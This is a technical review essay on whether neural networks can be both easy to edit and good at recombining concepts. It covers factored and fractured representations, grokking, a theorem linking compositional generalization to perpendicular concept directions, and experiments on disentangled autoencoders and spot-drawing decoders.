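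Reuse can help with both aims, as a small example shows. Suppose a network has to recognize objects with one of ten shapes, one of ten colours and one of ten positions. A factored code needs 30 entries, one for each shape, colour and position, while a code for whole combinations needs 1,000, one for each possible object. If an engineer wants the network to output "crimson" instead of "red", the factored code needs one change. The code for whole combinations needs 100, because it has a red entry for each of ten shapes in each of ten positions. If the engineer misses five of them, the network will label some red objects "crimson" and others "red".

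The factored code is also much better at recombination. If training covers 200 of the 1,000 objects, the code for whole combinations has no entry for the other 800. The factored code can represent all of them, provided that each of the 30 values occurred in training and the network learned to distinguish them. Ten images are enough to show every value once, but each colour would then occur with only one shape, and the network couldn't learn from those images whether "red" refers to the colour or the shape.

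The gap grows quickly with the number of factors. For f factors with ten values each, the factored code has 10f entries and the other has 10ᶠ. Changing one value takes one edit in the factored code and 10ᶠ⁻¹ edits in the other.

Factored codes can confuse objects that appear together, which resembles the multitasking problem. If the network sees a red square and a blue circle together, the active entries are red, blue, square and circle. A blue square and a red circle activate the same four, at least if the code ignores position. Researchers call this the binding problem. *Bound by semanticity* (2025) reports a trade-off between generalizing and telling several items apart, in networks from very simple ones to vision-language models. This confusion is a drawback of reusing concepts, but it doesn't make red any harder to edit.

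### Edits for one use only

Editing and reuse do conflict when an engineer wants to change a concept for one use but not another. Suppose a network uses colour both to name objects and to sort them into bins, and the engineer wants dark orange objects to count as red for sorting but not for naming. The engineer can edit just the sorting copy if each use has its own copy of red, but if both uses share one representation, any change to it affects both.

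If a network keeps a separate copy of a concept for each task, what it learns about the concept in one task doesn't carry over to the others. If it later gets better at recognizing red in poor light while learning to name objects, its sorting won't improve. It may also have no copy for sorting of a colour it has met only in naming, in which case it can't combine that colour with the sorting task. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example. If a model had one mechanism for arithmetic in calculus and another for arithmetic in physics, a better method learned in calculus wouldn't help it in physics.

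However, many edits to one use of a concept don't require a separate copy of it. In the nine-task example, a network with only three representations still has nine links from features to responses, so an engineer could change how colour affects key presses without changing how it affects words. Similarly, sending red objects to a different bin only requires changing the link from red to sorting. But changing a link isn't enough to change which objects count as red for one use if the shared representation already determines that for both uses. The conflict is therefore limited to edits that change a concept's content for only some of its uses.

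A concept's representations in different tasks can also be separate but related. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) found that language models represent numbers in distinct subspaces (sets of directions) for different numerical tasks, but that a linear transformation can turn many of these representations into one another. An engineer who knew the transformation could work out what a change in one task should look like in the others. These copies would be easier to keep consistent than unrelated ones, although the engineer would still have to make each change.

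### Fractured and unified representations

A network can also have both defects at once, with copies of the same concept (fracture) and overlap between different ones (entanglement). Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation and hypothesize that ordinary training tends to produce it. Their ideal is a unified factored representation, which stores each regularity once and keeps independent ones apart. They compare the fractured entangled kind to code that a programmer has copied and pasted into many files, and the unified factored kind to a program that defines each function once.

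Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favourites from 15 at a time. The site then combined and mutated the networks that drew the chosen pictures. Kumar and colleagues converted this network into a standard layered form. They then gave a second network of the same form random weights and trained it by gradient descent (the usual method, which repeatedly adjusts all weights to reduce the error) until its skull looked the same.

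Because the only input is a position, each neuron's activity can also be drawn as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and distinct neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output. The neurons between input and output show irregular patches, many of which look nothing like a skull.

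In the bred network, changing some single weights opened the skull's mouth or closed one eye and left the rest of the skull recognizable. In the trained network, changing any single weight distorted the picture in a meaningless way. Similarly, changing one weight in a bred picture of an apple only swung the stem from side to side, while in the trained version, changing the weights that affected the apple's size changed the stem as well. The contrast doesn't seem to depend on looking at individual neurons, because Kumar and colleagues found it again when they changed weights along random directions, which would have revealed tidy structure in a rotated set of coordinates.

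This is a direct counterexample to the idea that reuse and editability conflict, since the network with more reuse was also much easier to edit. But the evidence covers only three pictures from a site with thousands, and one network per picture. People had selected the bred networks over many generations, partly for how interestingly they varied. The networks also differ in size. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) reports that the bred skull network has only 147 non-zero weights out of 5,478 in the layered form, so each weight might be expected to do more.

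A more basic limit is that drawing a single picture doesn't test recombination, because training covered every pixel and left no new combinations to test. Learning that skulls are symmetric also does little to help a network that has to draw only one. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on thousands of skulls might produce a unified representation. Their evidence from language models is weaker still. In all three trials of each problem, GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers but gave a total of 10 instead of 9 for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4 got both right, but nobody can tell from the answers alone whether it has one procedure for addition or just more copies that work.

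Lehman and Stanley tested whether the bred networks are also easier to retrain. They trained each network on one rectangle of its picture, such as the skull's mouth, with a target that changed in small steps to an altered version and then back to the original. After 30 rounds, across four alterations, the bred networks had 2.9 to 12 times less error in the rest of the picture than conventionally trained ones. This test favoured the bred networks, because each alteration came from changing one of their own weights. On two alterations made with an image editor, the bred skull network still did better in the long run, but its lead on pixel error appeared only after 26 to 67 rounds, and it had trouble fitting larger open mouths.

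The bred network's advantage mostly disappeared when the alteration was an X painted on one side of the skull. It had slightly more pixel error than the trained network but did better on a measure of overall visual similarity. The network draws both sides largely with the same weights, but the X belongs on only one side, so this edit has only one use.

In Lehman and Stanley's simplest example, a network computes the absolute value of x as max(0, x) + max(0, −x) and then multiplies the result by a single weight, which sets the slope on both sides of zero. Reducing that weight flattens both sides, even if the training examples include only positive numbers. The change on the negative side is useful propagation if the engineer wants the function to stay symmetric, but spillover if only the positive side should change. Even when the change is suitable, making too large a change at once can break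 the symmetry. The hand-built networks kept it well when training moved the slope from 1 to 0.25 in five or more small steps, and less well when the slope jumped there directly.

### When training unifies a concept

The top left cell of the table would matter little in practice if ordinary training always fractured concepts. *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* (Freeborn, 2026) argues that fracture is the default but not inevitable. Large networks can fit the same data in many ways, and common solutions include patchworks that fit each region of the data separately. Gradient descent tends to find a patchwork first because this is easier than finding a rule that covers every region. Once the patchwork gets every training example right, the training objective does not push the network to reorganize.

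Freeborn's main example is arithmetic on a clock face, where 10 + 5 = 3. A small transformer trained on some of the possible sums first memorizes them and fails on the rest. Long after its training accuracy reaches 100%, it begins to get the unseen sums right, which researchers call grokking. Analysis of such networks shows that by then they have learned a single method, which treats addition as combining rotations and, on a 12-hour clock, replaces 144 separate answers. This is a clear case in which moving from storing separate answers to reusing one method made recombination possible.

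Freeborn identifies two conditions for this change. The network needs lasting pressure towards simple solutions, which here came from weight decay, a penalty on large weights. It also needs a simple regularity that it can represent. The way the input presents the numbers may matter too. Language models that learn arithmetic as a small part of predicting text often lack these conditions, and Freeborn cites work that found separate rules of thumb in such models.

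The account fits the clock example well, but weight decay itself may not be essential. Freeborn says that without it the network goes on memorizing indefinitely, whereas Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, cite earlier work in which networks grokked without it. They also add another source of pressure by training a second network to compress the first one's internal activity and penalizing the first when that activity is hard to compress. On division modulo 97, this cut the steps needed to grok about 12-fold compared with weight decay alone. It also made the internal activity of picture-drawing networks visibly more regular, so gradient descent can produce more unified representations than it usually does. The speed-up is evidence about generalization, but it doesn't establish that the resulting concepts are easier to edit.

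Network structure also matters. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found compositional solutions only in some sparse networks, and only within a narrow range of depths that depended on the target. Outside that range, gradient descent reached fractured solutions without obvious signs of failure. All of this evidence comes from small networks, and it's unclear how often large language models meet these conditions.

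### Claims that remain to be tested

The general argument fails, but several narrower claims could still make editability costly:

- **Recombination tolerates overlap.** If networks recombine concepts well even when their directions overlap heavily, reducing overlap would help editing and do nothing for recombination. If recombination itself needs little overlap, the two aims favour the same geometry.
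- **Separating concepts doesn't ensure reuse.** A network might represent red and square without any overlap and still fail on red squares, because the computations that read these concepts learned only the trained combinations.
- **Language models keep several copies of what they know.** An edit to one copy would then change some answers and miss others, and two-hop questions should show this most clearly.
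- **Training for separation creates copies.** If a network reserves different modules for different domains, each may have to learn the same concept again. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility for mixture-of-experts models, which send each input to a few of many subnetworks, but they also say that such a division might reduce entanglement.

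## Whether recombining concepts requires separate directions

Uselis and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a model can generalize compositionally only if changes in different concepts move its representation in perpendicular directions. This is the main theoretical support for the idea that recombination itself requires little overlap between concepts.

### Conditions and conclusion of the theorem

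The theorem is about an encoder and linear readouts. The encoder turns an input, such as an image, into a list of numbers called an embedding. A concept is a whole attribute, such as colour, and "red" and "blue" are two of its values. The readouts score each possible value of a concept by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. Only the readouts are trained, using some of the combinations of concept values.

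Uselis and colleagues set three requirements. Divisibility means that every combination of values has at least one possible embedding that the readouts would assign to it. Transferability means that readouts trained on any permitted training set are correct on every combination. Stability means that readouts trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every input. If one training set leads to a 90% probability that an image shows a cat, another can't lead to 70%. Transferability implies divisibility, so the result depends only on transferability and stability.

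The main proposition assumes that every concept has two values and that the readouts learn by gradient descent on cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. It covers two rules for choosing the training set. The first allows any 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, where k is the number of concepts. The second uses an anchor combination and the k others that differ from it in exactly one concept. With ten concepts, the training set contains 513 of the 1,024 combinations under the first rule and 11 under the second.

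If a model meets all three requirements under either rule, its embedding of every combination is a sum with one term per concept:

z = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₖ

Each term depends only on the value of its own concept. Changing blue to red therefore adds the same vector to the embedding for every shape, and this vector is perpendicular to the one that changes a circle into a square. The converse also holds in this setting, so a model with this geometry meets the requirements.

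### Two concepts at an angle

Suppose an embedding represents colour (blue or red) and shape (circle or square). Turning blue into red adds a vector a, and turning a circle into a square adds a vector b, both of length one. The colour readout measures how far the embedding lies along a. If a and b are perpendicular, changing the shape doesn't affect the colour reading. If they are 60 degrees apart, b has a component of 0.5 along a, so turning a circle into a square changes the colour reading by 0.5, half as much as turning blue into red.

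Whether this causes errors depends on the readout that training produces. With two binary concepts, both rules permit any three of the four combinations. On such data, gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin readout, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class. If the red circle is missing from training, the nearest red and blue examples are the two squares. They differ by a, so the readout points along a. It gives 0.5 for the blue square and 1.5 for the red square, so the boundary is at 1. It also gives 1 for the red circle, so it can't classify it. The boundary is too high for circles because the only red example in training was a square, and its shape added to its reading.

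If the red square is missing instead, training produces a readout perpendicular to b. This readout ignores shape and classifies the red square correctly. The same embeddings thus lead to different readouts for different training sets, which violates stability.

The table shows what happens to a red circle left out of the training set at several angles. It uses the proof's scale, on which the nearest training examples score +1 and −1. On this scale, a red circle in the training set always gets a 73% probability of being red.

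| Angle between a and b | Effect of flipping the shape, as a share of a full colour flip | Probability of "red" for the missing red circle |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0% | 73% |
| 84° | 10% | 69% |
| 75° | 26% | 62% |
| 60° | 50% | 50% |
| 45° | 71% | 40% (wrong) |

At any angle between 60 and 90 degrees, all four training sets produce readouts that classify every combination correctly, and only the probabilities differ. In this example, the directions must be exactly perpendicular for stability, but only reasonably far apart for accuracy on new combinations.

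### Why the theorem holds

The general proof relies on the same facts about maximum-margin readouts. Each combination that contains red is the only red example in one of the anchor training sets. The only example of a class always lies on the margin, so it scores exactly +1. By stability, every permitted training set gives the same colour readout, so every red combination scores +1 on it and every blue combination scores −1. The colour score therefore can't depend on shape or any other concept.

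A maximum-margin readout also points along the shortest line between the two classes. Uselis and colleagues compare training sets with neighbouring anchors to show that this line joins two combinations that differ only in colour. Flipping the colour therefore always adds the same vector, parallel to the colour readout. Flipping the shape doesn't change the colour score, so the shape vector must be perpendicular to the colour readout and therefore to the colour vector. They state the theorem for both rules but write out the argument only for the anchor sets.

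This argument depends on ordinary training. Uselis and colleagues also show that if embeddings are sums of parts that aren't perpendicular, it is sometimes still possible to recover the parts and build correct readouts from them. However, gradient descent doesn't reliably find those readouts.

### The number of dimensions

A separate result shows that an embedding needs at least k dimensions for linear readouts to classify k concepts correctly in every combination. Each binary concept adds one boundary, and the k boundaries must divide the space into at least 2ᵏ regions, one for each combination. For example, three binary concepts have eight combinations, but three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so two dimensions are too few. Extra values per concept don't raise the minimum, because many values can lie along one direction.

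This bound doesn't depend on stability or on perpendicular directions, but training may need more dimensions than the minimum. Uselis and colleagues optimized embeddings directly to find the smallest size that reached 99% accuracy. Cross-entropy over the values of each concept needed about k dimensions, while a loss that treats each value as a separate yes-or-no question often needed around 2k.

### Measurements on image models

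Uselis and colleagues then checked how closely existing models match the predicted geometry. They tested CLIP and SigLIP, two families of models that learn from captioned images, and DINO, which learns from images alone. Their three main image sets vary four to seven attributes, such as shape, size, position and background. They estimated the part of an embedding that belongs to a value such as "red" by averaging the embeddings of all images with that value. They then added these parts together and measured how much of the variation in the embeddings the sums explain.

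The sums explained 40% to 60% of the variation, compared with 12% to 42% for an encoder with random weights. The models are therefore partly additive, but these scores are less impressive than they seem, because in one of the paper's toy cases an embedding with no information about one of its two concepts still scored 56%.

The angles were closer to the prediction. The average absolute cosine between the directions for different concepts was 0.09 to 0.12, or about 83 to 85 degrees. The random encoder averaged 0.32, so training brings the directions nearer to perpendicular. They still overlap more than random directions would, which have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03 in 768 dimensions, a typical size for these models.

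Models with more additive embeddings were also more accurate on unseen combinations. This held whether the readouts were trained on 0.1% of the combinations or on nearly all of them, although the trend flattened where most models were close to perfect. This is a correlation across models, and a better encoder might score higher on both measures for some other reason. The comparison also used only the additivity score, so it doesn't show that models with more nearly perpendicular directions recombine better. Most of the tested concepts had more than two values, and the main comparison trained on 10% of combinations, so the experiments test an unproved extension of the theorem.

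### From geometry to editing

Editability has to be inferred from this geometry, because the theorem doesn't address editing. If each embedding is a sum of concept vectors, and changes to different concepts move it in perpendicular directions, an engineer can turn blue into red by adding one vector to an image's embedding, without changing the readouts for shape and size. This avoids spillover to the other concepts in the grid, but only for that image and those readouts. Changing the encoder's weights to do the same for every image is harder, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it's possible.

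The inference also doesn't extend to values of the same concept. Changing how a model represents red without affecting orange requires those two values to be separate, but the theorem doesn't constrain the angle between them. In the trained models, the average absolute cosine between directions for values of the same concept was 0.53 to 0.55. In one CLIP-type model, the six sizes of a simple shape lay almost on a single line, so moving "medium" along that line would only turn it into another size.

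Directions don't have to be perpendicular for clean editing either. In the 60-degree example, suppose the colour readout is perpendicular to b and the shape readout is perpendicular to a. Adding a then changes the colour score but not the shape score, even though a and b overlap. But a colour readout of length one picks up only 87% of the colour change, so noise in the embedding matters more.

Recombination and editing can therefore both fail when the readout for one concept responds to changes in another. This is evidence against a conflict between the two aims, at least for linear readouts. In a model that meets the theorem's conditions, each readout is reused for every combination, and the concepts overlap little.

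### Angles as predictors of errors

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, tested more directly whether overlap between concepts predicts which combinations a language model gets wrong. For each combination, they computed a score called compositional interference from the directions of its parts. The score is half the absolute value of the cosine when there are two directions, and is based on the direction that overlaps most with the rest when there are more. They calculated it without running the model on the combination itself, but used results from a tenth of the data to choose which layer to measure.

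They estimated the directions differently in each of three tests:

- SCAN is a set of artificial commands such as "jump twice". They trained small transformers on 4% to 80% of the distinct commands and averaged the hidden states for each word, such as "jump", over the commands that contain it.
- For two-hop questions, they used the hidden state at the end of each single question, such as "author of *1984*" and "birth year of George Orwell". They kept only the cases in which the model answered both single questions correctly, so that missing facts couldn't explain a failure.
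- For multilingual recall, they compared the hidden state of a question in English with a set of directions typical of text in the target language. Here the model has to combine a fact with a language.

They then ranked the combinations from most to least interference and measured how well this ranking put the model's failures first. On their measure, a random ranking's score equals the model's failure rate, and a perfect ranking scores 1. The table gives some of the results. Its first row shows the strongest correlation found on SCAN.

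| Test | Model | Random ranking | Ranking by interference | Correlation of interference with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, trained on 4% of commands | small transformer | 0.30 | 0.46 | −0.28 |
| Two-hop questions | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.78 | 0.87 | −0.21 |
| Two-hop questions | OLMo 7B | 0.79 | 0.84 | −0.15 |
| Two-hop questions | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.21 |
| Facts in Dutch | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.22 | 0.42 | −0.29 |
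| Facts in Chinese | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.59 | 0.65 | −0.08 |

The effect is consistent but small. A correlation of −0.21 means interference accounts for only about 4% of the variation in whether individual two-hop answers are correct. When Lu and colleagues averaged the questions in bins, the correlation's magnitude rose to at least 0.85, but averaging removes most of the differences between individual questions. Interference can help a developer find a group of harder questions, but it only weakly predicts whether the answer to any single question will be correct.

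For Llama 3.2 3B, the prediction beat the random ranking in all ten languages tested. For two other models, it did so in 19 of 20 combinations of model and language, and 18 of those results were statistically significant. The exception was Qwen2.5 14B in Chinese. Lu and colleagues suggest that this model, which was trained on a lot of Chinese, may retrieve some facts directly in Chinese instead of going through an English-centred representation. That would be a case of copying, in which the angle between the English fact and the Chinese directions no longer matters, but they didn't test this explanation.

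The two-hop result depends heavily on one preparatory step. Hidden states cluster by type of prompt, and Lu and colleagues subtract each cluster's average before measuring angles. Without this step, the correlation for Llama 3.2 3B changes from −0.21 to +0.18. They explain that question types differ in both typical angle and difficulty, which hides the negative relationship within each type. The relationship did appear within the separate groups, and an automatic method found the clusters for the other two models.

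It's also unclear how much of the prediction comes from the angles themselves. On SCAN, interference predicted errors better than word frequency or co-occurrence did in 11 of 13 settings, and the relationship mostly held among commands of equal length. But Lu and colleagues also compared 75 models trained on identical data from different random starting weights. If each model's own geometry drove its errors, a ranking based on that geometry should predict them clearly better than one based on another model's. On average, a model's own ranking placed 42nd of 75 at predicting its errors, counting up from the worst, while chance would give 38th. The difference is statistically significant but small, so most of the predictive signal seems to be common to all models trained on the same data. None of these experiments changed an angle to see whether the errors changed too.

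### Limits of the theorem

Stability requires identical probabilities for every input after retraining on any permitted set, which no real model is likely to achieve. Uselis and colleagues call it an idealization and leave an approximate version to future work. Without stability, they can construct embeddings that linear readouts classify perfectly even though sums of parts explain only 32% of the variation. In some of these constructions, many embeddings lie so close to a boundary that small disturbances would cause errors. Stability is therefore a sensible goal for a reliable model, but a model can pass an ordinary test of recombination without it. The theorem also keeps the encoder fixed and retrains the readouts on many datasets, whereas in practice developers train an encoder once, on one dataset.

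The theorem applies to networks with nonlinear layers only if everything before the final linear layer is treated as part of the encoder, so it constrains only the input to that last layer. Concepts could overlap heavily in earlier layers as long as later layers separate them. Methods such as ROME and AlphaEdit usually change weights in middle layers, where the theorem gives no guarantee.

A layer can also hold more recoverable concepts if the readout is nonlinear. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between storing concepts as a linear sum and being able to recover them with a linear readout. For a million concepts, of which at most 100 are active at once, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000, leaving out constant factors. A typical transformer layer has around 4,000 dimensions, which is enough for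 nonlinear recovery but not for linear recovery.

This doesn't contradict the minimum of k dimensions, because that minimum applies when the readouts must be correct for every combination of the k concepts. In superposition, only a few concepts are present in any one input. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that, under this condition, even linear readouts can recover a number of concepts that grows exponentially with the number of neurons, with a small error.

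Recombination is also possible under superposition, at least in principle. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested inputs that combined known concepts in new ways. For instance, training might pair concept 1 with concept 2 and concept 2 with concept 3, and the test would then pair 1 with 3. A method that was given the true directions and searched for the few active concepts separately for each input recovered them almost perfectly, so the overlap had not destroyed the information. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to find the concepts in another network's hidden states, failed on the new combinations, mainly because they had learned the wrong directions. This is also a problem for editing, since an engineer needs the right direction to change a concept.

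Lu and colleagues suggest why overlap might still matter in real models. The guarantees of perfect recovery assume no noise and an ideal readout. If each readout is slightly off, the error can grow with the length of the combined hidden state. For two active concepts of strength one, that length is 1.41 if their directions are perpendicular and 1.73 if they are 60 degrees apart, so the worst-case error rises by about 22%. This is consistent with angles having a modest effect on errors, but it doesn't show that real networks fail for this reason.

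The theorem also doesn't cover relations between objects or the binding problem, because Uselis and colleagues describe each image only by a list of values. An embedding that only adds up a part for each object would be the same for a picture of a cat on a person and a picture of a person on a cat, since both contain the same two objects. The theorem doesn't cover two-hop questions either, because a sum of parts doesn't determine which lookup comes first.

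## Why separate representations are not enough

In the setting of the theorem by Uselis and colleagues, separate directions are also sufficient for recombination, because only a linear readout follows them. But most networks have many nonlinear layers after the point where concepts become separate. Those layers have to learn what to do with each combination, and they may learn this only for the combinations in the training data.

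### The hope for disentangled representations

In the late 2010s, many researchers trained networks to produce disentangled representations, in which each factor of variation, such as shape or position, has its own units. They hoped a network that learned shape and position separately could combine any shape with any position.

Much of this work used variational autoencoders (VAEs), in which an encoder compresses an image into a code of about ten numbers and a decoder reconstructs the image from the code. A training penalty pushes the numbers towards independence, and a larger penalty usually makes the code more disentangled.

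Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested this hope on simple images of shapes. In the easy test, they left one narrow combination of all five factors out of training: small ellipses in the bottom right corner, within a certain range of rotations. In the harder one, they left out all squares in the right half of the image, but kept squares on the left and other shapes on the right. They ran similar tests on 3D scenes, where the harder test left out oblong objects in half of the colours.

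Montero and colleagues measured disentanglement by predicting the true factors from the code and checking how far each number in the code mattered for only one factor. The models' scores varied widely, but every model passed the easy test and failed the harder one. On the held-out squares, the more disentangled models tended to draw the most similar shape they had seen in that place, while the less disentangled ones drew a blob. Montero and colleagues also removed the encoder and gave a decoder the true factor values, which are a perfectly disentangled code, but the decoder still failed the harder test.

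*Lost in Latent Space*, a 2022 follow-up by Montero, Bowers and colleagues, showed that encoders fail too. Most of the models in its main analysis scored above 0.95 out of 1 for disentanglement. As before, the held-out combinations included squares on the right and oblong objects in half of the colours. A third set of images held out cylinders in half of the vertical positions. The encoders gave the held-out images the wrong codes, often shifted towards combinations from training. Encoders trained to output the true factor values made the same kind of error. A high disentanglement score on familiar combinations therefore doesn't guarantee that the code stays disentangled on new ones.

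The same models succeeded when the held-out factors affected different parts of the image, such as the colours of the floor and the wall. A network can handle these by learning a separate rule for each group of pixels. Shape and position are harder because together they determine the same pixels. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still treats such interacting factors as the hard case.

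In *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022) trained VAEs on a random 10% of all factor combinations. They then used 500 labelled images to train linear models to read the factors from the VAEs' latent code, and tested them on the other 90% of combinations. They scored disentanglement in four standard ways, and none of the scores was positively correlated with accuracy on new combinations. A larger independence penalty generally raised the disentanglement scores and lowered accuracy. The layers just before or after the latent code also generalized better than the code did.

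This doesn't show that separation itself was harmful, because a larger penalty also reduces how much information the code can carry.

### More room for each factor

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Vector-based Representation is the Key*, replied that one number per factor is too few. They changed three existing methods to represent each factor with a vector instead of a single number, made the opposite change to a fourth, and repeated Xu and colleagues' test. The table gives average results on 3D scenes, with disentanglement on a scale from 0 to 1.

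| Method | Disentanglement, single numbers | Disentanglement, vectors | Accuracy on new combinations, single numbers | Accuracy on new combinations, vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.44 | 0.55 | 39% | 96% |
| β-TCVAE | 0.65 | 0.31 | 47% | 98% |
| SAE | 0.87 | 0.63 | 90% | 98% |
| VCT | 0.86 | 0.85 | 58% | 80% |

Vectors improved accuracy for every method but disentanglement for only one. In β-TCVAE, disentanglement fell by half while accuracy doubled. The extra capacity therefore seems to matter more than the separation. An ordinary autoencoder with no independence penalty also improved when Yang and colleagues enlarged its code. But the larger code has to carry new information, because repeating each learned number several times had no effect.

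Their results do suggest that good separation and good recombination can coexist. Among runs of the same vector-based method, those with higher disentanglement were more accurate on factors with a few distinct values, though not on factors with many. *FlowComposer* (2026) also reports that removing the component that separates attributes from objects clearly lowered scores on unseen pairs on all its datasets.

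### A decoder that draws spots

The clearest evidence comes from Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*. They gave a decoder inputs that were already perfectly separated, so any failure had to come from later layers. The decoder receives an x and a y coordinate through separate input units and draws a blurry spot at that position in an image of 28 by 28 pixels. Training leaves out all spots centred in a square in the middle of the image. The training spots surround this square, so every x value and every y value still occurs.

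Given coordinates deep inside the held-out square, the decoder drew several spots in the wrong places, each lined up horizontally or vertically with the correct position. This happened with several ways of encoding the coordinates, and a fully connected decoder gave similar results. Some networks could draw spots just inside the square's edge, where they overlapped with training spots.

Liang and colleagues explain the extra spots with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are and so how much a training example influences the answer to a new input. Let κx be 1 if two positions have the same x coordinate and 0 otherwise, and define κy in the same way for y. The kernel is

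K = κx + κy − κxκy

It equals 1 if either coordinate matches. The last term prevents an exact match from counting twice.

Take a grid of five by five positions with the middle nine held out, and ask for a spot at (3, 3). The 16 training positions then compare with it as follows:

| Training position | κx | κy | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (3, 5) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 3) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
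| (5, 3) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The other twelve | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the decoder averages the matching training images, it draws four spots at a quarter of full brightness and nothing at (3, 3). A correct answer requires both coordinates to match, but no training spot was at (3, 3), so κxκy is zero for every training example. The real decoder doesn't behave exactly this way, but the similarities between its images broadly follow the kernel's pattern.

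The experiment has a weakness: pixels deep inside the held-out square stay dark throughout training. Training covers every coordinate but never requires the decoder to light those pixels, which may explain part of the failure. It can't explain the whole failure, because a new architecture combined with extra training penalties made the decoder work without any new kinds of training images. In Montero and colleagues' experiments, decoders also failed to draw squares in places where other shapes had appeared.

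### How later layers mix the coordinates

To track the separation through the decoder, Liang and colleagues measured how each layer's activity changes when x or y changes slightly. Call these two changes a and b. The separation score is

1 − |a·b| / (|a|² + |b|²)

The score is 1 if the changes are perpendicular and 0.5 if they are identical. Both the score and the accuracy of a linear reader in recovering the coordinates declined gradually from layer to layer. The layers also stretched and compressed the space of positions, especially around the held-out square. Liang and colleagues suggest that this happens because the inputs form a complete plane but the training images form a plane with a hole, so the layers distort the plane and mix the coordinates to fit the images.

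Pokel and Grewe (2026), in *Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks*, reproduced the failure and found that deeper convolutional decoders had larger errors on held-out positions relative to their errors on familiar ones. This fits the idea that each layer adds to the mixing, although neither paper isolates the mixing as the cause.

### Changes that repaired the decoder

Liang and colleagues found two ways to make the decoder generalize. One was to change the architecture so that each coordinate value has its own map, the same size as the image. With 28 values for x and 28 for y, this makes 56 maps. One training penalty limits the number of patterns that make up a map, and another discourages large differences between entries along its rows and columns. With these penalties, the map for an x value tends to form a vertical stripe, and the map for a y value a horizontal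 one.

The new maps weren't enough by themselves. Without the penalties, the decoder had the lowest error on familiar positions but the highest on held-out ones. The penalty on the number of patterns helped only slightly by itself. The penalty on differences helped much more but raised the error on familiar positions. With both penalties, the decoder did best on held-out positions and kept its error on familiar ones low.

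The other repair kept the ordinary decoder and added pictures of single stripes to the training data. Each stripe shows one coordinate, with a placeholder for the other. After training only on stripes, the decoder drew a cross when it received both coordinates, so it had learned to add the stripes. When the training data also included some ordinary spots from outside the held-out region, the decoder learned to draw only the place where the stripes intersect, including at positions it had never seen. Stripes light the pixels in the held-out region, so this repair also removes the weakness in the original experiment.

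Adding stripes to the training set also greatly reduced the amount of data needed. For images N pixels wide, the number of examples needed to get 90% of coordinates right grew as N³ when training on spots alone. With the mixed set, about 2N stripes and 7N spots were enough, or roughly 250 images for a width of 28. Doubling the width doubles this number, but multiplies the number needed with spots alone by eight.

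Pokel and Grewe also fixed the decoder with a new architecture. Each layer of their network has a library of simple weight matrices and combines a few of them for each input. Learning changes only those matrices. In the spot task, this network had low error on both familiar and held-out positions.

All these fixes come from a toy problem, and Liang and colleagues don't claim that the fixes will work everywhere. Larger image generators have a similar weakness, though it may have other causes. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models, a common type of image generator, on combinations of two concepts, such as colour and number of objects, with ten values each. They held out up to 80 of the 100 combinations, and the models' ability to produce unseen combinations collapsed as more were held out.

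### What a compositional code can support

*When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) proves a more general limit. It considers representations in which the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share, so a red circle is as similar to a red square as to a blue circle. The theorem covers kernel models, which train only a linear readout on a fixed internal representation. Very wide neural networks can behave approximately like kernel models.

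For an input with two components, such a model's output on a training example has the form

f(a, b) = f₁(a) + f₂(b) + f₁₂(a, b)

The last term can store any answer for a specific pair, so the model can fit any training data. But the model has learned no such term for a new pair, so its output for that pair is just f₁(a) + f₂(b). It can therefore recombine two components only if a sum gives the right answer.

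Any sum of this kind must satisfy f(3, 3) + f(2, 2) = f(3, 2) + f(2, 3), because both sides contain the same four terms. In the spot task, let spots be one pixel wide and let f be the brightness of the pixel at (3, 3). Then f should be 1 for the request (3, 3) and 0 for the other three, so the left side should be 1 and the right side 0. All four positions are held out, so no kernel model with this code can draw them all correctly.

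Lippl and Stachenfeld's example of an impossible task is inferring that A and C belong to the same group from the facts that A matches B and B matches C. A model that scores a pair by adding a separate score for each item can't do this. Suppose A and C are in one group and D and F in another. The matching pairs (A, C) and (D, F) must score high, and (A, F) and (D, C) must score low. But the two sets of pairs have the same total, because each item appears once in each set.

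Other tasks are possible in principle but can still go wrong. One is to add two symbols' hidden values. If the representation also encodes specific pairs, training puts some of the answer into f₁₂, and this part is missing for new pairs. Let S be the share of the representation devoted to each single component, and p the number of symbol values that occur in training with every partner. On new pairs, the model's answer is the correct sum multiplied by

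m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

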